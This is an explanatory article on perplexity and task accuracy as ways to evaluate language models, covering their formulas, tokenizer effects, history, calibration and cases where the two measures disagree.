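# Perplexity and task accuracy as measures of how well a language model suits its uses

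## What perplexity and task accuracy measure

Perplexity and task accuracy are two scores for a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text from outside its training data, and is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Task accuracy is the share of test items that the model gets right in a job such as answering exam questions or sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Developers use both to judge how well a model suits what people want to use it for. A model that predicts text better usually does such jobs better too, but there are exceptions, and researchers disagree about how common and serious they are.

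### From next-token probabilities to a score

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are mostly common words and fragments of rarer ones. The usual way to build the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, is to start with single characters and repeatedly add the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens as a new token (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, *Language Models*, 2023). At each position in the text, the model uses the tokens so far to give every token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1.

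The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication, through a rule of probability theory called the chain rule. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, with the upright bar read as "given",

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, give an example using a model that looks back only one word. They fitted it to questions people had asked a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. For "I want English food", the probabilities of the four words are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011 and 0.5, and the probability that the sentence ends there is 0.68. The product is about 0.000031. It is small mainly because "English" has a probability of only 0.0011 after "want", since few people in the data wanted English food.

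Raw probability makes an awkward score. Every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so a long text always looks worse than a short one, and the products soon become too small for a computer to store accurately. Researchers therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying, and divide by the number of tokens. The result is the log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × [ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

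perplexity = exp(log-perplexity) = (1 / P(w₁ … wₙ))^(1/n)

Log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy loss, because training minimizes it. When it is measured on a base model (one pretrained on large amounts of text, with no further training), people often call it pretraining loss. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the same in either case, as long as the exponential uses the same base as the logarithm.

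Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a text. A token with probability p has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits, so the surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The average is 2 bits per token, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. Equivalently, the four probabilities multiply to 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. A model that always gave a probability of 0.25 to each of four tokens, including the true one, would also have a perplexity of 4, which is why people read this score as an effective choice among four options.

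Perplexity, the effective number of options, can be well below the number of possible ones. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a language whose only words are red, blue and green, and a test text that runs "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. Another that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text, although all three colours remain possible. They also compare three models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that looked back one word had 170, and the one that looked back two words had 109.

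Perplexity has a minimum of 1, which a model reaches only if it gives every token in the text a probability of 1, and it has no upper limit. One bad prediction can raise it sharply. If the third token in the four-token example had received a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.125, the perplexity would have risen from 4 to about 13. A probability of zero for any token in the text would make it infinite.

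The lowest perplexity a model could reach on real text is above 1, because nobody can predict every word another person writes. *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* (The Gradient, 2019) describes log-perplexity as the sum of the language's own unpredictability and a penalty for the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. A better model can reduce only the penalty. Nobody knows exactly how unpredictable the language is, so we can't tell from perplexity alone how far a model is from the best possible score, whereas an accuracy of 90 per cent leaves 10 per cent to gain.

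### Test text and context

The definition assumes held-out text, which developers keep out of training and use only for scoring. If test sentences slip into the training data, the model can memorise them, and its perplexity drops without it getting better at predicting new text. Serrano and her co-authors advise checking for such a leak when perplexity is very close to 1. Jurafsky and Martin recommend held-out text of the kind the model will meet in use, such as chemistry lectures for a model that will help transcribe them. A model has a separate perplexity for each text collection, so a figure means little unless the collection is named.

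Perplexity also depends on how much context the evaluator allows. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, can take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so evaluators have to split longer texts. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* compares two ways of splitting the same set of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2's perplexity is 19.44 with separate blocks of 1,024 tokens and 16.44 with overlapping blocks, which give nearly every scored token at least 512 tokens of context.

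The model was the same in both runs. The first tokens of each block are hard to predict because little or nothing comes before them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that they nonetheless keep separate blocks in lm-eval, their popular testing library, because overlapping blocks need more computing. Either method works for comparing models, provided every model is tested the same way.

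### Tokenizers and per-byte scores

Comparing models that use different tokenizers is harder, because dividing by the number of tokens no longer means the same thing for each model. For example, two models might score the same English text of 1,000 bytes. A byte is a unit of computer storage that can hold one unaccented letter.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the text | 300 nats | 280 nats |
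| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Nats per token (log-perplexity) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Perplexity | 3.32 | 4.06 |
| Nats per byte | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Bits per byte | 0.433 | 0.404 |

Model B is the better predictor. Its total loss on the text was 20 nats lower, so it gave the text a probability about 485 million times higher (e²⁰). Yet its perplexity is worse, because its tokenizer cuts the text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise researchers, in the later textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, to use perplexity mainly to compare models with the same tokenizer.

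The common remedy is to divide by bytes, since the number of bytes belongs to the text and no tokenizer can alter it:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

Model B scores better on this measure, as it should. A realistic conversion rate is about 4.73 bytes per token, based on *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), where 1,732 tokens of English web text covered 8,192 bytes. At that rate, a perplexity of 10 corresponds to 0.70 bits per byte. Some researchers prefer to take the exponential again and report a byte-level perplexity, as in *zip2zip* (2025), a study of models whose vocabulary changes while they run. This would be 1.35 for model A and 1.32 for model B. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses bits per byte on 18,523 held-out documents, also to compare across tokenizations.

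Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, though many papers call it independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested this on models that had learned nothing and so spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each token then takes log₂ V bits, and the score is log₂ V times the number of tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary raises the bits per token and lowers the number of tokens, but the two effects do not cancel. The vocabulary size with the best score was about 24,000 for English web text, 504 for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian.

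Some tokenizers lower the bits per byte on ordinary text before the model has learned anything. They turn common strings into single tokens, so even a uniform distribution over the vocabulary gives ordinary text a higher probability than unusual text of the same length. If a tokenizer instead split text into blocks of equal length, a uniform distribution would give exactly 8 bits per byte at any block length.

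Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no replacement score can remove this difficulty. Ideally, only the true probabilities would get the best score, identical predictions would get identical scores, and untrained models would get equal scores whatever their tokenizers. No score can have all three properties when two untrained models make different predictions. Bits per byte lacks the third, so untrained models can get different scores. In the example above, model B and its tokenizer together did predict the text better, so the measure is not wrong, but part of the lead may come from the tokenizer rather than from what the model learned.

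Frequent strings also dominate the average in perplexity, even when it is computed per byte. The benchmark *Paloma* (2023) therefore offers an additional measure that averages the scores separately for each vocabulary item, which shows how well a model handles rare strings.

### Task accuracy

Task accuracy is the fraction of test items that the model answers correctly. A standard test is MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 25 per cent.

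The hard part of measuring accuracy is deciding what counts as the model's answer. As Biderman and her colleagues describe it, the evaluator often computes the probability of each option given the question, by the same chain rule as before, and takes the most probable option as the answer. Accuracy then depends only on which option is most probable, not on the size of its lead. The options can be the letters A to D or the full text of the answers. Longer answers are at a disadvantage because more probabilities are multiplied together, so evaluators often divide each option's log-probability by its length in bytes. Evaluators can also let the model write freely and use a program to extract the answer from its text. They often have to do this because several companies do not disclose their models' probabilities.

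These details can matter more than the differences between models. Biderman and colleagues ran five models on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, once with the answer texts as options and once with letters. Switching to letters raised Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy from 56.7 to 81.3 per cent and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2 to 25.9 per cent, close to chance, while Llama-2-7B's hardly changed. Comparisons of accuracy therefore depend on conditions, starting with the wording of the prompt. The Gradient's explainer understates this when it treats 90 per cent accuracy as certainly better than 60 per cent on the same test set, but a lower perplexity as proving little until one knows the vocabulary, the context length and so on.

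Perplexity and accuracy can be computed from the same probabilities on the same text without changing together. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models, bits per byte on the MMLU answer letters ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 as the vocabulary changed, while accuracy stayed at 22.95 per cent. They also examined 85 trained models from an earlier study, which had the same layers and training documents but different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and results was −0.30 on school mathematics problems, −0.28 and −0.22 on two sets of programming tasks, and +0.02 on a test of English grammar. It would be near −1 if lower bits per byte reliably went with better results.

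Their explanation splits a model's loss on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question into three parts. The first depends on how likely the model is to answer with one of the listed options, the second on how likely it is then to choose the right one, and the third on how likely it is to use the exact wording when several wordings would do. Accuracy depends only on the second part. Across 49 released models, four benchmarks and two ways of posing the questions, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the loss from answering in the expected form, which does not affect accuracy.

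The task scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs, and noise of that size weakens any correlation. The 85 models were of similar size and were trained on the same documents, so the study did not test whether perplexity tracks accuracy when models grow or train on more data.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Jurafsky and Martin classify perplexity as an intrinsic evaluation, which scores a model without regard to any application. An extrinsic evaluation puts the model into an application and measures how much the application improves. For a speech recogniser, this means running the system once with each candidate language model and comparing the accuracy of the transcripts. In their view, only an extrinsic evaluation can establish that an improvement helps the task at hand. It also takes a lot of resources, which is one reason the field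 adopted perplexity as a quick substitute. An improvement in perplexity usually accompanies an improvement in the application but does not guarantee one, so they recommend confirming it on the real task where possible.

Accuracy on a benchmark such as MMLU falls between the two. It measures how well a model does a task rather than how well it predicts text, but hardly anyone needs a model to answer those particular questions. They stand in for broader abilities such as factual knowledge and reasoning. Serrano and colleagues point out that researchers narrow a broad ability down to a task they can measure, and that a product must then do more than the task, such as respond quickly and pose little risk. Film reviews are a fair test for a program that judges film reviews, but the same program may misjudge reviews of toothbrushes, where "runs for a long time" is praise.

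Benchmarks can leak into training data too. MMLU is on the web, developers train models on web text, and a model trained on the questions will have inflated accuracy. Neither perplexity nor accuracy, then, directly measures usefulness, and comparing them often means comparing two proxies for it.

### Perplexity of a model, a prompt or an output

The perplexity formula needs a model and a text, and the number changes when either one does. Researchers have put it to several uses under the same name. (The AI search company called Perplexity is unrelated.)

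To evaluate language models, researchers measure each model's perplexity on the same held-out text. The model with lower perplexity predicts the text better. This is the sense of perplexity people use when they compare it with task accuracy.

Researchers can use perplexity to examine a prompt, the text that a user gives to a model, by keeping the model fixed and varying the wording. A low value means that the wording is predictable to that model, not that the model is better than others. *Ask a Local* (2025) detects invented statements in a model's answers by comparing the perplexity of individual words across several models. Because the models' perplexity scales differ, it uses each model's perplexities on the words of the question, which should contain no invented statements, as a baseline for the words of the answer. It leaves out up to five tokens at the start of the question, where perplexity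 is often high because there is little context.

Researchers also compute the perplexity of text that a model has generated, usually with a second model as the scorer, and treat a low value as a sign of fluent writing. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found that low perplexity does not indicate fluency. They conditioned several models to write about given subjects, such as carrots, and scored the output with a separate model, OLMo2-13B. Among five examples that they print, the passage with the lowest perplexity, 4.29, repeats "carrots are carrot". Two plain sentences on the carrot as a source of vitamin A scored 5.15, and a well-formed opening to a story about a rabbit scored 17.47. The highest perplexity, 50.31, was for the question "What is the sound of the carrot?", which is grammatical but short and unusual.

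Macocco and his co-authors had a large language model rate the fluency of the texts, after finding that its ratings agreed substantially with their own on a sample of 1,200. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was 0. For a much cruder measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, the correlation was 0.81. Repetitive text explains a good part of this, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. They acknowledge that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models with one another. In that setting, the evaluator chooses the text beforehand, so a model cannot improve its score by writing something dull.

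## Why perplexity became the standard score

### Shannon's guessing game and IBM's speech recogniser

Perplexity is based on entropy, which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined in 1948 as the average number of bits per symbol that the most efficient code for a text source would need. Entropy is high when the next symbol is hard to predict. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely at every point, English would have an entropy of log₂ 27, or about 4.76 bits per letter. The real figure is much lower, because each letter depends on the letters before it. Published tables of letter frequencies gave 3.32 bits when one preceding letter was known and about 3.1 bits when two were, but no tables existed for longer contexts.

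In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon avoided this problem by using people, who know a great deal about the statistics of their own language. A subject guessed an unfamiliar text one letter at a time, trying each letter until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject guessed 79 correctly on the first try, and only eight took more than five guesses. Shannon pointed out that the list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage, since someone who guessed in exactly the same way could rebuild the passage from it. He calculated limits on the entropy from how often each number of guesses was needed. With 100 letters of context, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The samples came from a single book, a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and he warned of considerable sampling error.

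The word "perplexity" came from IBM, where Frederick Jelinek took over a new speech recognition group in 1972. As Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls, the group looked for the word sequence W that was most probable given the sound signal A, which means finding the W that maximises

P(A | W) × P(W)

P(W) is the probability of the words before the sound is taken into account, and Jelinek's group called the program that calculates it a language model. At first the recogniser only had to handle sentences from small artificial grammars, and the group needed to know how difficult each grammar was. Other laboratories used the branching factor, the average number of words that could come next, which ignores how probable each of those words is. Jelinek's group replaced it with 2 to the power of the entropy and called this perplexity.

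A 1977 conference abstract by Jelinek and three colleagues shows why the choice of measure mattered. A test grammar from Carnegie Mellon University had 1,011 words and a branching factor of 35, while one of IBM's had 250 words and a branching factor of 7.32. The Carnegie Mellon grammar looks much harder by both measures, yet its perplexity per word was lower, at 6.41 against 7.74. Jelinek and his colleagues also acknowledged weaknesses in perplexity, including that it ignores how similar words sound.

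In these early uses, perplexity described a task, since the designers of an artificial grammar know its true probabilities. Around 1978, the group moved on to sentences from IBM's internal correspondence. Nobody knows the true probabilities of natural sentences, so the group estimated them from counts of three-word sequences. Perplexity then depended on how good the estimates were, and it became a way of comparing language models.

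Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, took this approach beyond speech. They trained a model that predicted each word from the previous two on 583 million words of news, novels, legal records and office letters, then tested it on the Brown Corpus, 500 samples of American prose named after Brown University. It scored 1.75 bits per character. They proposed the corpus as a public standard and invited others to beat their method, which they called "almost moronic" as linguistics. Because scores were per character, competitors did not have to agree on a vocabulary. They also insisted that a model's builders must know nothing about the test text. They noted that even limiting the model to the characters that occur in it would noticeably improve the score.

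### Entropy, divergence and code length

The theoretical case for perplexity begins with an equation that The Gradient's explainer, as described above, puts in words. Let P be the true probability of each next token in its context, and Q the probability that the model gives it. The expected log-perplexity, or cross-entropy, is the average of −log Q over text that really comes from P. Adding and subtracting log P splits it into two parts:

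H(P, Q) = −Σ P log Q = −Σ P log P + Σ P log(P/Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the source, and D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source. The divergence can never be negative. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Therefore

−D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(Q/P) ≤ Σ P (Q/P − 1) = Σ Q − Σ P ≤ 0

The divergence is zero only when Q equals P for every token that can occur, so only the true distribution reaches the minimum.

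Suppose that the next word is "tea" with probability 0.5, "coffee" with 0.25 and "water" with 0.25. The entropy is 1.5 bits. Three models score as follows:

| Model | tea | coffee | water | Expected log-perplexity | Divergence | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 bits | 0 | 50% |
| Overconfident | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.82 bits | 0.32 bits | 50% |
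| Wrong order | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 bits | 0.25 bits | 25% |

Accuracy here is how often the model's most probable word is the right one. The true distribution and the overconfident model have the same accuracy because both choose "tea". Log-perplexity distinguishes them, but it also ranks the overconfident model below the one that puts the words in the wrong order, even though the overconfident model is right twice as often.

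Perplexity can rank models even though the entropy of English is unknown. Every model scored on the same source has the same H(P), so it cancels when we subtract one log-perplexity from another, leaving the difference in divergence. The equation also shows that a model's cross-entropy is at least as large as the entropy, which is why the title of Brown and colleagues' paper refers to an upper bound. A better model gives a tighter bound. Their figure of 1.75 bits is above Shannon's range, probably because people predict English better than their simple model did. The two figures also cover different alphabets, 95 printable characters for Brown and colleagues and 27 for Shannon.

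All this assumes that text comes from a random process with fixed probabilities. This is a simplification because the probabilities vary between kinds of text. Log-perplexity measured on a finite text is also only an estimate of the expected value.

Log-perplexity is also a code length. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use any language model to encode a text of probability Q in less than −log₂ Q + 2 bits. The 1,000-byte text in the earlier tokenizer example takes up 8,000 bits uncompressed. Model A, with a total loss of 300 nats, would compress it to about 434 bits, and model B, with 280 nats, to about 405. The receiver needs the same model to decode the text, much as Shannon's guess counts were useful only to someone who guessed in the same way. The divergence is the number of extra bits per token needed because the model's probabilities are wrong.

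Conversely, if a compression program encodes a text in L bits, we can treat it as a model that gives the text a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. Better prediction and better compression are therefore the same problem. Pachocki (2026) starts from this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes perplexity as a shared measure for AI companies.

Brown and colleagues compared their model with ordinary compression on the same corpus. A simple code that gives common characters shorter strings needed 4.46 bits per character, and the standard Unix program "compress" needed 4.43, against the model's 1.75. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress 100 megabytes of English Wikipedia, provides a later comparison. According to The Gradient, the winning entry as of April 2019 used about 1.22 bits per character, and a neural language model called Transformer-XL had reached 0.99. This comparison favors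 the neural model, because perplexity ignores the size of the model, while the contest counts the size of the decompression program.

### What a perfect predictor could do

Suppose a model matched the true distribution. For any question that the text source itself would answer, the model would assign each answer its true probability. Choosing the most probable answer would give the highest accuracy anyone could achieve, because the expected accuracy on a question is the true probability of the chosen answer.

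The same probabilities would also serve other goals. Suppose a message is spam with probability 0.7, and a user minds losing a genuine message ten times as much as seeing a spam one. Deleting the message has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and keeping it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the filter should keep it, even though it is probably spam. The model would not need retraining for this user. Minimising log-perplexity therefore aims at a model that would be the best possible at every task within the text, which maximising a single accuracy score cannot do.

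A perfect predictor of a source's text can be relied on to answer a question correctly only if the source would. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, the mistake is the most probable continuation, and a perfect predictor of their text would repeat it too.

A more serious limit is that the guarantee holds only at zero divergence, which no real model reaches, so it does not imply that the better of two imperfect predictors is better at a given task. Log-perplexity is an average over all tokens, but the task may depend on very few of them. For example, a text of 1,000 tokens might contain one token that answers a question, with the correct answer certain from the context. Model C's loss averages 0.01 nats per token more than the true distribution's, or 10 nats in total. Model D's averages 0.02 more, or 20 nats in total. Model C has the lower perplexity, but all 10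 of its extra nats could fall on the answer, giving it a probability of only 0.00005. Model D could spread its 20 nats evenly over the other tokens and get the answer right. The theory allows this case, and experiments are needed to find out how often similar ones occur.

### Practical advantages

Perplexity needs no labels, because the next token in any text serves as the correct answer. To measure accuracy, researchers need inputs paired with the desired outputs, and a repeatable way to compare a system's output with them. Serrano and colleagues describe how much the difficulty varies by task. Labeled film reviews are easy to get, because review sites already pair reviews with star ratings. For translation, the Canadian Parliament publishes its proceedings in both English and French, but many pairs of languages have no such source. A sentence also has many good translations, so researchers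 must either pay human judges or use automatic scores such as Bleu, introduced in 2002, and they disagree about how well such scores match human judgments.

Training minimises log-perplexity, so developers can track the same number throughout. If it starts to rise on held-out text while still falling on the training text, the model is memorising. Log-perplexity also changes smoothly. If a model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.3 while a wrong answer stays at 0.4, its log-perplexity improves but its accuracy does not. This smoothness lets researchers fit curves to a series of small training runs and predict the log-perplexity of a much larger one, for instance to decide how much text to use for a model of a given size.

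Every token in the test text contributes a graded result to the perplexity score, whereas a multiple-choice question yields only right or wrong. The Brown Corpus has about a million tokens. If the loss on single tokens had a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error of the average over a million independent tokens would be 0.003 nats. Tokens in the same document are not independent, so the real error is larger, but it is usually small enough that slight differences between models can be detected.

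Finally, perplexity is not tied to one task. Brown and colleagues listed speech recognition, machine translation, handwriting recognition, transcription of stenotype (a form of machine shorthand) and spelling correction as tasks where lower cross-entropy leads directly to better performance. A research group could then focus on lowering perplexity and expect gains in all five. The claim was too strong, as speech researchers reported by the end of the 1990s.

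### The costs of accuracy

Accuracy has a larger sampling error than perplexity. If a model answers 70 per cent of a given kind of question correctly in the long run, its score on a test of 500 has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, so a score anywhere from 66 to 74 per cent would be unsurprising. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 2,000 questions. On MMLU, which has nearly 16,000, it is about 0.4 points.

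Testing two models on the same questions gives a more precise estimate of the gap in their accuracy, because only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If there are 50 such questions out of 500, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points. A one-point improvement, which a development team might achieve in a good week, would still be too small to distinguish from chance.

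Benchmarks also saturate. When two models score 97 and 98 per cent on 500 questions, the difference is five answers, and mistakes in the answer key can easily account for that. Perplexity has a minimum too, but models have not reached it. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's successive base models have kept improving on log-perplexity.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, had faulty tests as well as the leaked test questions described above. A model has to change a project's code, and automatic tests then check whether it has succeeded. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after trying to remove the impossible tasks from an older version, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped using it eighteen months later because, according to *Why we no longer evaluate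 SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the tasks during training, and some tests rejected correct solutions or checked for things the task had not asked for.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but in July it estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks were also broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026). If every broken task rejected correct work, a perfect programmer would score only about 70 per cent, and a model could score higher only if it had seen the tests or guessed their hidden requirements. Ganhotra argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, with checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

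Perplexity falls too when test text leaks into the training data, but the test text is easy to replace. A company can use text written after the training data was collected, or text it has never published. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI's figures come from a fixed held-out set taken from its own code. Private text is hard to leak, but outsiders cannot repeat measurements made with it.

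### What accuracy measures

The case for accuracy is that it directly measures how well a model does the task it will be used for. A company that wants to sort customer complaints cares how many go to the right department, and it can work out what each mistake costs. Nobody can say what a fall of 0.1 in log-perplexity is worth to that company without testing the model on complaints. Perplexity has a small sampling error, but a precise measurement of the wrong quantity can still lead to the wrong choice of model, so a noisy accuracy score on 500 real complaints would be better evidence.

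Raschka points out that perplexity is no direct test of whether a model gets its facts right, reasons well, does as it is told, behaves safely or writes a good answer from start to finish. A model can give high probability to common patterns in text and still answer wrongly. It can also become more useful in conversation after further training without predicting its original kind of text any better. This is a large gap now that developers do so much of their work after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as assistants. Developers can measure accuracy on the finished system, whatever training or tools went into it.

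### Where each score is used

Model developers still use perplexity as a standard score. Kaplan, chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, calls pretraining loss "an excellent research tool", partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka recommends perplexity for training curves and for ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one component of a model and keep everything else the same. Perplexity suits these uses well because researchers can hold the tokenizer, test text and context length fixed.

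Reports on released models mostly give benchmark scores. The shift to these scores was under way by 2019, when researchers had begun adapting pretrained models to other tasks. The Gradient's explainer from that year concluded that performance on those tasks mattered more than intrinsic scores such as perplexity, and pointed to collections of tests like GLUE and SuperGLUE. It also noted that papers rarely reported how the two kinds of score were related. OpenAI publishes results on various benchmarks with each model release. Companies now rarely share pretraining loss, and when OpenAI published its figures in November 2026, Raschka called the disclosure "great and rare transparency".

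## How lower perplexity can go with lower accuracy

A model can have lower perplexity than another model and still get fewer answers right, for two main reasons. Perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as on whether it is right, so a more accurate model can have higher perplexity if its confidence is poorly calibrated. Perplexity is also an average over every token in a text, so a large gain on the few tokens that matter for a task can count for less than tiny gains on all the others.

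### Confidence and correctness

The simplest case is a test in which every question has two possible answers. Suppose a model always gives its chosen answer the same probability c, and its choice is right on a share a of the questions. When it is right, its loss is −ln c. When it is wrong, the correct answer had a probability of only 1 − c. The log-perplexity over the whole test is therefore

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

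| Accuracy (a) | Confidence (c) | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.551 | 1.74 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.500 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.692 | 2.00 |

The model in the second row makes twice as many mistakes as the one in the first, yet its perplexity is lower. The first model is right nine times out of ten but gives its answers a probability of only 0.6. The low probability it gives each correct answer raises its perplexity.

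L is the cross-entropy between the distributions (a, 1 − a) and (c, 1 − c). For a given accuracy a, L is lowest when c equals a. The model is then calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Poor calibration accounts for 0.226 of the first model's loss of 0.551 nats.

Developers can correct this without changing any answers. A common method, temperature scaling, multiplies the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With two options, this multiplies the log odds by the same constant. The log odds are 0.405 for a probability of 0.6 and 2.197 for 0.9, so a factor of 5.4 turns every 0.6 into 0.9. The first model then has the perplexity in the third row, 1.38, which is well below the less accurate model's. But developers need questions with known answers to find the right factor, and they could use those questions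 to measure accuracy directly.

Too much confidence raises perplexity just as much. The model in the last row is also right 90 per cent of the time, but its perplexity is the same as that of a model that gives both answers a probability of 0.5 every time. Whether this penalty is reasonable depends on the use. For the spam filter in the previous section, where losing a genuine message was ten times as bad as seeing a spam one, the best decision is to keep a message whose true probability of being spam is 0.9. A filter that gave it a probability of 0.999 would delete it. The overconfidence doesn't affect someone who only reads the model's top answer.

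### Iso-perplexity curves

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, used the same formula to calculate how much more accurate a model must become to make up for an increase in confidence. They set the old model's log-perplexity L equal to that of a new model with confidence c′ and solved for the new model's accuracy:

a′ = (L + ln(1 − c′)) / (ln(1 − c′) − ln c′)

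Plotting a′ against confidence gives an iso-perplexity curve, which contains all the combinations of accuracy and confidence with the same perplexity as the old model. A new model below the curve has worse perplexity than the old one, even if it is more accurate.

For example, suppose the old model is right half the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6. A new model with a confidence of 0.8 needs an accuracy of 64.6 per cent to match its perplexity. At 0.9 it needs 72.3 per cent, and at 0.99 it needs 84.7 per cent. A model with 70 per cent accuracy and a confidence of 0.9 would have a higher perplexity than guessing. The required accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the confidence approaches 1, because a single mistake with complete certainty has an infinite loss.

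The curve can also slope downwards. If the old model is right 90 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.6, a new model with a confidence of 0.8 matches its perplexity at an accuracy of 76.3 per cent. Veličković and colleagues call such regions an "unjustified free lunch". They conclude that perplexity tends to favour less confident models, but here the more confident model gains, because the formula penalises confidence that is too low for a model's accuracy as well as confidence that is too high.

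A real model's confidence varies from answer to answer, so its measured perplexity and accuracy may not fit the formula for any single value of c. The researchers therefore also trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits, saved a copy every 100 steps over 5,000 steps, and tested each copy on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits.

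On the familiar lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On the 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, so copies with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident. Transformers are known to have trouble with this task on strings longer than those in training, which is why the researchers chose it. One model on one artificial task is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but it suggests that perplexity is a more reliable guide to accuracy when the test data resemble the training data.

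### Label smoothing

Researchers had already seen the trade-off in a translation system. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Transformer and trained it to translate. Ordinary training gives the correct token a target probability of 1 and every other token 0. Vaswani and colleagues used label smoothing, which takes a share of the target and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. They used a share of 0.1 and a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, so the correct token had a target just above 0.9 and each of the others about 0.0000027. A model that learned these targets perfectly would never be certain, and its loss on real text would be higher by up to −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats per token.

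They compared different amounts of smoothing on English-to-German translation, scoring the translations with Bleu, on which higher is better:

| Smoothing | Perplexity | Bleu |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 0.2 | 5.47 | 25.7 |

"Attention Is All You Need" reports that label smoothing makes the model "more unsure" but improves accuracy and Bleu. The model without smoothing had the third-lowest perplexity of the 20 versions tested, but 13 of the others had a higher Bleu score. Perplexity and Bleu mostly improved together when the model's size changed. Going from two layers to four and then six lowered perplexity from 6.11 to 5.19 to 4.92 and raised Bleu from 23.7 to 25.3 to 25.8. Perplexity was misleading mainly where the training method changed the model's confidence.

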